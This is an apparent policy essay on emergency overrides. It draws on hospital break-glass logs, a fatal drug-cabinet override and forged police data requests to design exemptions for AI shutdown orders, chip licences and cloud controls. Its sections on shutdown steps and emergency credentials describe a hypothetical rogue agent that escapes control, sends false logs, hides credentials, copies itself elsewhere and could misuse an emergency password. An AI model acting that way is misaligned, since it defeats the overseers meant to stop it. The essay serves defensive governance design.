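The best-known evidence comes from eight hospitals in Central Norway. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs and found that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for anyone to call them exceptions. A 2011 article by Carl Gunter, David Liebovitz and Bradley Malin gives the scale for one month: about 43% of some 12,000 users overrode the rules, and they opened the records of about 54% of roughly 99,000 patients in this way. (Hystad reports that staff used green-light access 54,096 times. That is almost exactly 54% of the patients, so it probably counts patients,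 and the number of overrides would be higher.)

Staff use the emergency override often because hospitals gave permissions by role and department, but patients move between departments. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, describes care as highly dynamic and often unpredictable. A patient may arrive with one diagnosis, pass through several wards and leave with another. Staff on each new ward have a good reason to read the record before the software shows that the patient is coming, so they use the override for events that happen every day.

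Hospital staff who often use emergency overrides can stop thinking about them. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, overrides accounted for about 15% of the documents staff opened, according to a project that Hystad cites. A third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose the reason they gave for an override. Of 17 heavy users interviewed, about half found the override irritating and the others said people get used to it.

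Riksrevisjonen tested the systems at four of Norway's largest hospital trusts in the spring of 2014 and found that staff knew little about the three kinds of access or when to use each. The listed reasons for access did not fit their work, and all four systems accepted any word or character as a reason. At the University Hospital of North Norway, the staff with blue-light access included secretaries and nursing assistants. When an employee there used green-light access, the record also opened for 24 hours to other staff, including people with no part in treating the patient.

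None of the four trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative. They made few checks, mostly at patients' request, and Riksrevisjonen concluded that whether they discovered snooping would be almost a matter of chance.

### Narrow permissions or abuse?

Nobody can say exactly how many of these overrides were abusive, because the reasons given are so poor and hardly anyone checked them. The evidence suggests that the main cause was overly narrow permissions. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons described needs that a better system could have met without an override. In a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, which Hystad also cites, 26.5% said that a lack of access had stopped them from doing their work.

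But 17.6% of the same group admitted reading a patient's record at least once out of curiosity or for another reason they did not consider professionally or ethically respectable. The survey doesn't show whether they used an override or a normal permission that was too broad. Either way, abuse was common enough that a hospital could not assume every unexplained override was legitimate.

Portuguese law reserves genetic information for a defined group of specialists, and in May 2009 the Porto hospital put a break-glass screen in front of its genetic reports. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, compares the logs before and after. In the 18 months before the change, staff outside the group opened genetic reports 842 times, with nothing to stop them. From the change to the end of 2012, they tried 5,608 times, giving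 up at the warning in 2,537 cases (45%) and going ahead in 3,071.

A warning that turns away almost half of unauthorised attempts is inexpensive and appears effective, but it can also stop people who needed the report without anyone at the hospital noticing. The logs don't distinguish these people from those who were merely curious. Of those who gave up, 93% closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline, and some may have taken the warning for a fault.

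Those who went ahead gave these reasons:

| Reason | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| I need to see this report urgently | 1,229 | 40% |
| I belong, or should belong, to the authorised group | 834 | 27% |
| Another reason, typed by the user | 1,008 | 33% |

In 525 of the typed reasons, users said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Together with the cases where users thought they should already have had permission, that makes 1,359 overrides (44%) that look like ordinary work the rules had failed to allow. Staff outside the authorised group made nine out of ten attempts to open genetic reports, which also suggests that the hospital had defined the group too narrowly.

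The fixed reasons were of little use to a reviewer. One frequent user claimed urgency in 134 of 137 overrides, and another claimed to belong to the authorised group in all 131. Either user could have been an honest specialist or a habitual snooper. Anyone invoking an AI exemption should therefore have to state a checkable fact, such as "no radiologist on duty from 20:00".

### What routine override does to an audit

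When staff use the override routinely, abuse is harder to find in the log that is meant to expose it. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff snoop through the override 50 times a month and a reviewer has time to check 500 entries, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each.

| Overrides per month | Share the reviewer can check | Snooping cases in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 50 |
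| 5,000 | 10% | 5 |
| 50,000 | 1% | 0.5 |

The amount of snooping is the same in each row. In the last one, a snooper has a 99% chance of escaping review each time, and the reviewer will usually finish the month without finding anyone. Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to audit the Norwegian log for misuse, because of its size and the uninformative reasons. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, another Norwegian thesis, came to the same conclusion for a large hospital, where checking even a few percent of the overrides would be a very large job. (Hospitals have since tried software that picks out suspicious entries.)

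Hospitals can reduce overrides by turning the routine ones into normal permissions. If nine in ten of the 50,000 overrides are ordinary work, this would leave 5,000 to review and save staff many clicks. But staff would no longer have to give a reason for the access these permissions cover. Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway, gave its staff broader access than it had wanted, partly because they found the overrides cumbersome. Riksrevisjonen criticised other trusts for giving employees more access than they needed. Wales went furthest with its shared emergency records, giving clinicians unrestricted access and making all use subject to audit, according to *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a review of research on unscheduled care.

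A more careful remedy is to grant access to records according to the treatment a patient is receiving. When a surgeon orders a check-up a year after an operation, for example, the order can give whoever carries it out access to the patient's record. Norway has required this since 2001, and the simulation suggested that it would reduce the auditing burden. In practice, it has helped less than its designers hoped. Hystad studied a hospital that had introduced it and found that staff still had to override the access controls extensively because permissions did not follow treatment closely enough.

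The model clause on shutdown orders could create the same problem. The hypothetical hospital network needs its imaging triage every night. If its manager had to declare a new emergency each evening for three weeks, and 300 other hospitals did the same, the regulator's duty officer would receive more than 6,000 nearly identical notices and might miss a false one. Registering the triage function in advance avoids this and reserves the override for unplanned events, which should be few enough for someone to read every notice.

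### The override on drug cabinets

Hospitals also have an override on the automated cabinets that store drugs on the wards, and using it can injure someone directly, which reading a record rarely does. Normally a pharmacist reviews a prescription before the cabinet releases the drug to a nurse. The override skips that review so that a nurse can get a drug at once, for example when a patient's heart has stopped.

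In December 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center went to get Versed, a sedative, for a patient who was anxious about a scan. She typed the first two letters of the brand name, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When she didn't find it, she used the override, typed the same letters and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She missed the warnings on the vial and gave the injection. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died the next day.

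There was no emergency, since an anxious patient can wait for a pharmacist. But the nurse, whom a jury later convicted of negligent homicide, told the state nursing board that staff at Vanderbilt used overrides every day and needed one even for a bag of fluids. She had an obvious reason to say this in her defence, but it also fits what the Norwegian logs show about people who override a control many times a week. The override may have saved her a few minutes, but it removed the only check by a second person that might have caught the mistake.

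The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, responded with advice to hospitals that included the following:

- Limit the variety of drugs that staff can take out by override, and review the list periodically.
- Require a prescriber's order before a nurse removes any drug, even by override.
- Monitor overrides to check that they were appropriate.
- Make users type at least five letters of a drug's name when they search, so that fewer wrong drugs appear.

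These restrictions still allow overrides for cardiac arrests. The limited list is the most useful idea for an AI regulator because it sorts drugs by how much harm a mistake would do, as well as by how urgently a patient might need them. A power company's emergency credentials could likewise unlock the model that balances the grid but not one that writes attack code, however urgent the request. The five-letter rule matters too, because a tired operator should not be able to release the wrong system by choosing the next item on a list.

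### What carries over to AI controls

Three conditions make break-glass access workable in hospitals, and an AI regulator can reproduce them with some effort. The first is that users are identified people. *Fact sheet 14*, part of the guidance to the Norwegian code of conduct, requires authentication strong enough for the log to show who really had access. Staff can easily defeat this by lending each other their user names and passwords, as Riksrevisjonen found at two of the four trusts. A shared "control room" account at a power company would likewise prevent the log from showing who had used it.

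The system also keeps a log, which someone has to review. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) write in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that the hospital must check what they call self-authorisation for abuse and treat clear misuse as a data breach. They also warn that an attacker who obtains an employee's privileges can exploit the same flexibility. The log would then wrongly attribute the attacker's access to that employee.

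Finally, hospitals can discipline staff who misuse emergency access. A doctor who snoops risks losing a job and perhaps a licence, and the hospital gains nothing from the snooping. Employer discipline works less well for AI, because the company may welcome the misuse if, for example, an engineer uses a hospital's emergency to justify keeping a profitable model running. A regulator therefore needs to be able to penalise the company as well as the engineer, since the company has more to gain.

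The warning screen may not transfer to AI control regimes at all. To the extent that it worked in Porto, it did so by making a person hesitate. The sepsis alerts in the hypothetical hospital network send requests to a model all day without anyone looking at a screen, and software will either fail at a warning or dismiss it automatically every time. The network's duty manager should see the warning once, when the exemption begins, and the software should then work within the limits the manager accepted.

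The largest difference is the harm one wrong use can do. Even hospitals do not fully meet Povey's condition of recoverability, because a patient can't make a neighbour forget a record the neighbour has read. But each override exposes only one patient's record and leaves an entry in the log. The harm from releasing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has no such limit, because anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall every copy. A court can order a company to delete the model that a training run produced, but it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

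The expected-cost reasoning from the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose that 99 out of 100 people who break the glass have a real emergency, and that refusing one of them does 50 units of harm. Letting all of them in is better than refusing all of them as long as:

0.01 × harm of a false grant < 0.99 × 50

The harm of a false grant must therefore stay below 4,950 units, or 99 times the harm of a false refusal. The harm from one wrongly opened record will almost always be below that limit. The harm from a stolen model that can break into power grids could exceed it, even though nearly every user is honest, and a review the next morning would only identify who took the model.

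Break-glass access suits an AI exemption when a dishonest user could gain only something small and temporary, as with an account that can return only sepsis scores. Copying a model's weights or switching off a safeguard should require an outsider's agreement first, even if that means a real emergency sometimes has to wait.

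## Building the exemption into chips, cloud services and shutdown orders

An exemption for a hospital's sepsis alerts works only if somebody can shut down everything else and leave the alerts running. Whether they can depends on where the shutdown happens. Closing one user account affects one customer, while cutting the power to a data centre can affect every company that keeps computers there.

### Six ways to stop a system

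Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, set out six steps for dealing with an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. The last column of the table adds the smallest thing that an exemption could spare at each step. (A cloud tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared cloud service.)

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail | What an exemption could spare |
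|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Nothing needs sparing, because monitoring alone stops nothing |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection and cancelling credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system holds credentials that nobody knows about | One user account or one cloud tenant |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control | One customer's access to the model |
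| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Individual machines |
| 5. Compelled disconnection from the internet | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Any missed connection leaves a way out | One network connection |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system has computing power abroad | Usually the whole building or nothing |

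Steps 2 and 3 suit an exemption best. A vendor that checks each request against a list of accounts can refuse every request except those from registered accounts, so the hospital's sepsis alerts continue while its billing stops.

The vendor has to load that list in advance, because the shutdown may happen without human involvement. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. The regulator should publish its register of exempt functions in a form that automated shutdown software can read.

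### Neighbours in the same building

Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, where several companies rent space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and sends the firm false logs. The developer of the original model cannot stop the agent because the licence gave the developer no control over the agent or its machines.

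Suppose the building holds 10,000 accelerators. The agent uses 300 of them and the hospital network's exempt functions use 200. If the building's operator cooperates, it can switch off only the agent's 300. If internet carriers disconnect the building, the sepsis alerts stop even though their machines still have power, because those machines no longer receive patients' vital signs. If a single supply feeds the building, the utility can cut off all 10,000 accelerators or none, so sparing the hospital would also spare the agent. For network and power cutoffs, the hospital therefore needs a fallback in another building more than an exemption.

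A grid cut-off is crude, and US law also makes it slow. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly, and that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. A court order might take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. The one advantage of going to court is that a judge could hear who else depends on the building, if somebody brings the register.

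Backup power can keep a data centre running even after a lawful power cut-off. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In the summer of 2024, 60 data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid at once and switched to their own generators, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025). A standard safety mechanism that protects their equipment triggered the switch.

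Federal emergency orders also rely on these generators. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the Energy Department let the grid operator Southwest Power Pool push data centres onto backup power during a heat wave, and had given another operator, PJM, the same authority six times since May. Such orders relieve the grid while the computers keep running. Losing grid power may barely affect some future sites. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, that plan to generate their own power.

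A shutdown order for a building therefore has to cover its generators. Switching them off requires the operator's help or forced entry, and an operator willing to help could have switched off the agent's machines at step 4. So a grid cut-off is useful mainly against an operator who refuses to cooperate and will eventually run out of fuel.

The same equipment could make the cut-off more precise. If the hospital's 200 accelerators had their own circuit and generator, the order could require shutting off everything else in the building while leaving that generator running. The hospital would have to pay for the wiring in advance, and the alerts would still need a network connection.

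### Chips that stop without a licence

A control on the chip itself would be finer than one on the building. The main proposal is offline licensing, in which an AI chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence. A regulator can then stop the chip by declining to renew the licence, even if the chip is somewhere no signal can reach. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that needs only new firmware, the software built into a chip:

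1. The regulator signs a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
2. The chip checks the signature and confirms that it has not used this licence before.
3. It subtracts from the allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, it looks for another licence and stops if it finds none.

The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

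Someone with physical access to the hardware might get around controls in firmware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of tiny security circuits across each chip. Each circuit independently checks for a valid licence and, without one, blocks a small but essential part of the chip's work. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without breaking the chip. On an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of the area.

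No regulator can order any of this today. In April, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware controls in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that on-chip metering and off-switches still needed research and development, with no functional prototypes. Ansari cites one estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work had begun that month, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. In 2024, Petrie's best case was a firmware version within a year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that chips already in data centres will keep working for a substantial period, whatever regulators require of new ones.

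The closest product on sale to an exemption built into a chip is NVIDIA's commercial licence for software that lets several virtual machines share a chip. Without a licence, a virtual machine starts at full capability and slows down in stages. According to NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, the restrictions include disabling CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on the company's chips. This protects NVIDIA's revenue but would be a weak safety control, because the slowdown depends on the time since the machine started, and a user could presumably restart it to regain full speed.

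Petrie's designs close that gap by discarding any unused allowance when a chip loses power, but this creates a new danger for hospitals. Suppose a storm cuts both the power and the network, and the generator starts a minute later. The chips have lost their allowance and cannot request another, so the hospital has electricity but no sepsis alerts. The 2024 design partly solves this by letting a chip store unused licences and load one when it restarts. However, Petrie warns that an abuser could stockpile licences in the same way. A reasonable compromise would let registered hospital chips hold one spare licence that lasts three days.

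This kind of licence applies to a chip regardless of what the chip is running. Exempting the hospital network would mean renewing the licences for 200 chips and keeping the network's registered functions on them, although cloud companies normally move work between chips. Petrie (2025) suggests that later versions of the licence could permit only particular models or approved workloads, which would suit an exemption much better.

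Somebody also has to be available to sign emergency licences at night. *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that whoever holds the signing key is in effect the governing authority. A thief with the key could license any chip, and if every copy were destroyed, all the chips would eventually stop for good. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together, but several signatures are hard to collect at night. Chips could accept a second key for emergencies, which could license only registered chips, and only for 72 hours. Since the 2025 design fixes the public half of each key in the circuit, engineers would have to include the emergency key before manufacture, years before anyone needs it.

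In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose slowing a chip down instead of shutting it off, because a full shutdown also disrupts harmless work on the same chip. Their circuits would restrict the chip's access to memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100 running parts of language models, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%.

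For some functions, throttling could replace an exemption. If imaging triage normally takes one minute per scan, it would take five at a fifth of the speed, well within the hospital's tolerable outage of 30 minutes. However, medical imaging models may respond differently from the language models in the simulation. Throttling also leaves a dangerous model running. An attack program that took one minute to write would take five, and that delay is unlikely to prevent harm.

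### How long a licence should last

A licence that lasts L days lets a hospital run for up to L days after it loses contact with the regulator. It also lets an abuser run for up to L days after the regulator decides to stop renewing. How often the chips renew matters too. If they renew every r days, then:

time a hospital can count on = L − r

longest time an abuser can continue = L

If chips renew a seven-day licence only when it runs out, the hospital may have just an hour left when the network fails. Daily renewal guarantees the hospital at least six days, while an abuser still gets at most seven. Frequent renewal therefore helps the hospital with almost no loss of safety, as long as each new licence replaces the old allowance instead of adding to it.

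The next table compares three licence lengths, using invented numbers and assuming that chips renew their licences every few hours. In one year, 40 hospitals lose contact for more than a day. Four of them lose it for more than a week, and none for more than a month. Each hospital whose AI stops suffers 50 units of harm. The regulator also revokes the licences of ten abusers, who each do 20 units of harm a day until their licences run out.

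| Licence | Hospitals whose AI stops | Harm to hospitals | Harm by abusers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
| 7 days | 4 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The seven-day licence does best here, but the one-day licence is better if an abuser does more than 30 units of harm a day. At 200 units a day, total harm is 4,000 units with the one-day licence and 14,200 with the seven-day licence. The 30-day licence looks poor in either case, because a week is normally long enough to restore contact some other way. Petrie (2025) suggests using satellite links or carrying licences to the site on a storage device.

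A regulator can set different lengths for different users. Chips that run only registered hospital functions could have seven days, and all others one day. A remote clinic that a courier cannot reach in winter might have a month, if its chips can run only a diagnostic model.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

A fail-open system keeps running when it cannot reach the control that authorises it, while a fail-closed system stops. An abuser could escape control of a fully fail-open system by unplugging its network cable, but a fully fail-closed system in a hospital would stop whenever the cable failed. A licence with an expiry date combines the two approaches by letting a disconnected system run until the licence expires and then stopping it.

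Some commercial products are more lenient. Azure Local, which runs Microsoft cloud software on a customer's own machines, must connect to Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. Otherwise it enters a reduced mode, but virtual machines that are already running continue as normal. This leniency makes sense for a software company, which knows its customers and would lose them if it shut down their factories over a broken connection, but it would not stop an abuser whose program was already running.

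Hospitals could still benefit from a reduced mode like this, in which a chip whose licence had expired would keep running the sepsis model it had already loaded but could not load any other. Microsoft also offers a version that works without a connection, and applicants for its preview had to show a valid business need. An AI regulator could give a ship or an Antarctic station a similar standing exemption from the duty to stay in contact.

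A chip's behaviour after its licence expires also matters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or continue at reduced capacity. In one scheme Ansari describes, chips fall to 1% of their normal performance. The hospital network's 200 accelerators would then do the work of two. Its sepsis alerts alone need 80, so for patients the reduction would amount to a shutdown.

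Whether a system fails open or closed should depend on the harm it could do if misused. An account that can return only sepsis scores can safely fail open for days, but a model that writes attack code should fail closed within minutes. A power company that needs such a model for defence should arrange a second connection.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider would struggle to enforce an order that lets a customer keep 200 accelerators running "for hospital use only". *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) finds that providers already hold billing records and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware. From these, providers can probably work out how much computing power a customer has used and whether a job is large-scale training or inference (the ordinary use of a finished model). They cannot tell what data a model was trained on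 unless they have access to the customer's code and data. For the same reason, they cannot tell whether the 200 accelerators are processing medical scans or invoices.

Even detecting training is less reliable than the reported accuracy suggests. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Accuracy of 95% also produces many false alarms when abuse is rare. If 5 of 1,000 exempt tenants were secretly training models and the software was right 95% of the time about each tenant, it would flag about 55 tenants, of whom 50 would be innocent. An alarm alone therefore justifies telephoning a hospital, but not cutting off its service.

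A drafter should replace "hospital use only" with conditions that somebody can check:

- The cloud provider checks that the tenant stays within its allowance and does no large-scale training.
- The model's vendor, whose systems handle each request, checks that the account sends only scans or vital signs and receives only rankings or risk scores.
- The hospital keeps every other kind of work out of the exempt account.

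The second check is the strongest, but it is missing when a hospital runs its own model on rented machines. Confidential computing may eventually fill that gap by isolating a program inside the chip and letting the chip prove to an outsider which program is running, without revealing the data. Ansari reports that current versions for AI chips do not yet support jobs spread over several chips, which rules out large training runs. A sepsis model may well be small enough to fit on one chip, so hospitals might be able to use the technique sooner than AI developers can. Confidential computing would prove that the chip was running the approved sepsis model, but not that the data came from real patients.

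### Suspending the block but keeping the log

Monitoring systems usually block forbidden requests and record what happened. An emergency exemption should be able to suspend the blocking but not the recording.

Suspending the block leaves a regulator relying on what Povey called optimistic security, which needs a log because nobody can punish misuse that left no trace. Logging is also less likely to harm the patient, since a log entry takes a fraction of a second, while a block may withhold a diagnosis. And blocking never catches everything. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested software that supervises robots. It stopped about 96% of unauthorised actions in simulation, and a reviewer would need the log to find the rest.

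The rule is harder to apply when logging fails. If the law forbids any unlogged use, a crashed log server will shut down the sepsis alerts, the kind of accident exemptions exist to prevent. But an abuser could exploit a law that allows unlogged use by crashing the server on purpose. The best solution is to keep a second log on the hospital's own machines. Suppose the network scores 2,000 patients every five minutes, which makes 576,000 entries a day. At 500 bytes each, three weeks of entries would take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The hospital can send them to the regulator once the server is working again.

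If the local log fails too, the cloud provider's billing records still show when the account was active and how much computing power it used. The hospital cannot delete those records because they belong to another company. They would justify another day of use for an account that can return only risk scores, but not for one that can write code.

Logs can also expose patients. The 30-day retention that Anthropic requires by default for its Mythos models would leave a hospital's requests, with any patient details in them, on a company's servers. Most of the time, a reviewer does not need those details. The shared log can record the time, account, function, model version and amount of computing power, together with a fingerprint of each request and answer. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The hospital keeps the originals, and a reviewer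 who asks for one can check that it matches. (The hospital should mix a secret random value into each fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could test guesses about a patient until one matched.)

Logs that leave out the text work less well for a general-purpose model, because a request for attack code and a request for a discharge letter can look the same in them. For accounts using such a model, the log has to include the content in encrypted form, and an independent reviewer has to hold the key. An exemption may never suspend the record that someone used the system, when, and how much.

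The model clause for shutdown orders could therefore gain two more paragraphs:

10. An exemption may suspend a block but not the log. If the main log fails, the operator keeps a local one and submits it within 24 hours of the repair.
11. If no log is possible, only functions with restricted outputs may continue, for up to 24 hours, and the operator tells the duty officer at once.

### Emergency credentials

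Someone at the hospital has to be able to activate the exemption, but an AI agent must not. An account that stays on during a shutdown is an obvious place for a rogue agent to hide. The agent that Colgan and colleagues imagine has already broken into hospital systems, and they note that real agents have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about. If the emergency password is in a file on the hospital's network, an agent that reads the file could declare an emergency itself.

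He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a system in which agents that manage cloud systems hold no lasting credentials and can only propose changes. A separate service approves each proposal and issues a certificate. A third program, the broker, checks that the request matches the certificate and that nobody has revoked it. If both checks pass, the broker creates a temporary credential for that one change and uses it to make the change. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud, the shortest time Amazon allows.

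The broker fails closed, rejecting all requests after five seconds if it cannot reach the service that lists revocations. In He and Yu's tests, it rejected all nine kinds of invalid or unverifiable request, submitted 1,000 times each. But none of the nine involved the emergency path, and the tests assumed that Amazon's and Kubernetes' own access controls worked and that no agent had credentials hidden elsewhere.

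Only people can use the emergency path. A certified operator signs an override with a credential that no agent shares, under a separate policy, and each override triggers an alert and a permanent log entry. This separation is right, but the override still depends on the broker, which checks the operator's signature and carries it out. He and Yu acknowledge that if the broker fails, all changes by agents stop. As they describe the design, the emergency path would fail too. A hospital needs at least one emergency path that does not depend on the broker, the system most likely to have broken.

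Microsoft's guidance for Entra, its service for managing log-ins, advises organisations to keep at least two emergency accounts that do not depend on their usual sign-in system, so that administrators can still get in when that system is down. The accounts do not belong to any particular person, because the usual administrator may be ill or may have left. As with a shared control-room account, the log therefore shows that somebody used the account but not who.

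A hospital can solve both problems by keeping a physical security key in a sealed envelope that two named members of staff have to sign for. An AI agent can't open the envelope, and the signatures show who took the key. The key should activate only the functions on the register. The duty manager could then restore the sepsis alerts at night without also being able to switch off the log or load a different model.

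## Checking who is asking and whether the emergency is real

Whoever handles an emergency request has to check both that the requester is who they say they are and that their claim is true. A genuine duty manager who signs for the emergency key may still have invented the emergency. It is easy to check one and assume the other. Technology companies have repeatedly given customers' data to criminals who posed as police officers with an emergency. Phone companies gave records to real FBI staff who claimed emergencies, and in many cases there was no emergency.

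### Criminals posing as police

American technology companies normally require a warrant or subpoena before they give police a customer's details. An officer can skip that step with an emergency data request, which attests that someone could be hurt or killed if the company waits. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) explains that any police force can send one without a judge's approval. In *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this a backdoor without the technology. He has long argued that criminals will use any backdoor built for the police.

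In mid-2021 Apple and Meta gave hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in response to forged requests, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022). The hackers apparently sent the requests from hacked police email accounts in several countries. Some requests carried the forged signatures of real or fictional officers, and the hackers may have copied the format from genuine requests in those accounts. They used the data to harass people and probably to commit financial fraud.

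The chat platform Discord also complied with a forged request. It had confirmed that the request came from a genuine police account, but later learned that a hacker controlled the account.

Companies usually granted such requests. Apple provided data in response to 93% of the 1,162 emergency requests it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta in response to 77% of 21,700 in the first half of 2021. Most of these requests may well have been genuine. Allison Nixon, a security researcher quoted by Claims Journal, said that company staff had quietly saved lives many times because they were free to respond quickly. Abolishing emergency requests would therefore stop companies from granting fraudulent ones, but would also make them refuse genuine ones.

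By 2024 criminals were selling forged emergency data requests. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that one seller charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request and claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. That November, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that forgers use urgency to cut checks short. Some had written that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered. PayPal refused a forged request about child trafficking, even though it included a case number and a legal code.

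The frauds have continued. In December 2025 TechSpot reported that a hacker had used the name of a real officer in Jacksonville, Florida, to get data from the cable company Charter Communications. The hacker said it took "all of 20 minutes". In September 2026 *Revolut Gave Customer Data to Scammers After Fake Government Requests* (Waqas, 2026) reported that the banking app had handed over customers' passports, verification selfies and Bitcoin records. The scammers had used a government agency's genuine email domain, so checking the sender's address would have failed, as it did at Discord.

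### What the companies changed

Some forgeries are crude enough for a careful clerk to catch. EFF, an American digital-rights group, describes an impostor who left out a form the state requires, named an officer who did not exist and wrote from a free Proton Mail account. The FBI advises reviewers to look for doctored signatures and citations of legal codes from the wrong country. These checks take minutes and are worth making, but a forger with a stolen official email account and a genuine request to copy will pass them.

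The larger change has been advance registration. Technology companies now rely on portals that vet officials before accepting their requests, according to TechRadar's *Hackers posing as law enforcement are tricking Big Tech*. One portal, Kodex, handles police requests for about 60 companies and scores each official on their history of valid requests. When it catches a forged request to one company, it can warn the others. KrebsOnSecurity reported that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests Kodex processed in the year to November 2024 (30%) failed a second check. Some of those may have come from honest officers with poor paperwork, so 30% isn't the rate of fraud. But companies that relied on an email address alone would not have made a second check.

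Criminals have responded by offering hacked or fraudulently created Kodex accounts for sale. Registration also doesn't stop an official from selling access. The National CIO Review's *Hackers Masquerading as Cops Exploit Loophole in Big Tech Data Requests* describes an officer who allegedly considered letting hackers use his account for a share of the profits.

An AI regulator should copy the register but probably not the score. A police force sends emergency requests all year and builds up a record, while a small hospital may ask for an AI exemption once in a decade. If the score were based on past requests, the hospital would get the lowest rating when it needed help.

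Kodex's founder, Matt Donahue, also warns that an impostor may start with a request that seems harmless. A scammer might ask a bank to freeze an account, then return weeks later as a familiar contact and ask for the money. With AI exemptions, the first request could be to update the hospital's phone number on the register. The regulator should confirm any such change through the old number, then wait a few days before relying on the new one.

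### Real agents and doubtful emergencies

The FBI's "exigent letters" came from genuine officials. In each letter, FBI staff asked a phone company for immediate access to calling records, citing "exigent circumstances". They usually added that they had already submitted a subpoena request to a US Attorney's Office. The practice began in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and moved in 2003 to a new headquarters unit that analysed phone records for terrorism cases. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010).

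The inspector general's first report, in March 2007, counted at least 739 letters covering about 3,000 phone numbers up to the end of 2005. The 2010 review attributed 722 letters covering more than 2,000 different numbers to the headquarters unit between March 2003 and November 2006. The unit also obtained records or other information on at least 3,500 numbers without a letter, using email, phone calls or sticky notes, according to the *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010).

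Fine told Congress that many of the letters were sent when there was no emergency. Nobody knows exactly how many, because the unit didn't record its reasons or keep copies of the letters. Some letters concerned grave threats, including a plot to set off explosives. Others concerned fugitives and leaks to the press, and one sought the phone records of reporters at the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, although the agent on the case had told nobody that it was urgent. Staff also disagreed about what "exigent" meant. Some thought it meant a threat to life, while others thought it meant that a high-ranking official wanted the information. The unit's first permanent chief said it meant "rapidly moving events".

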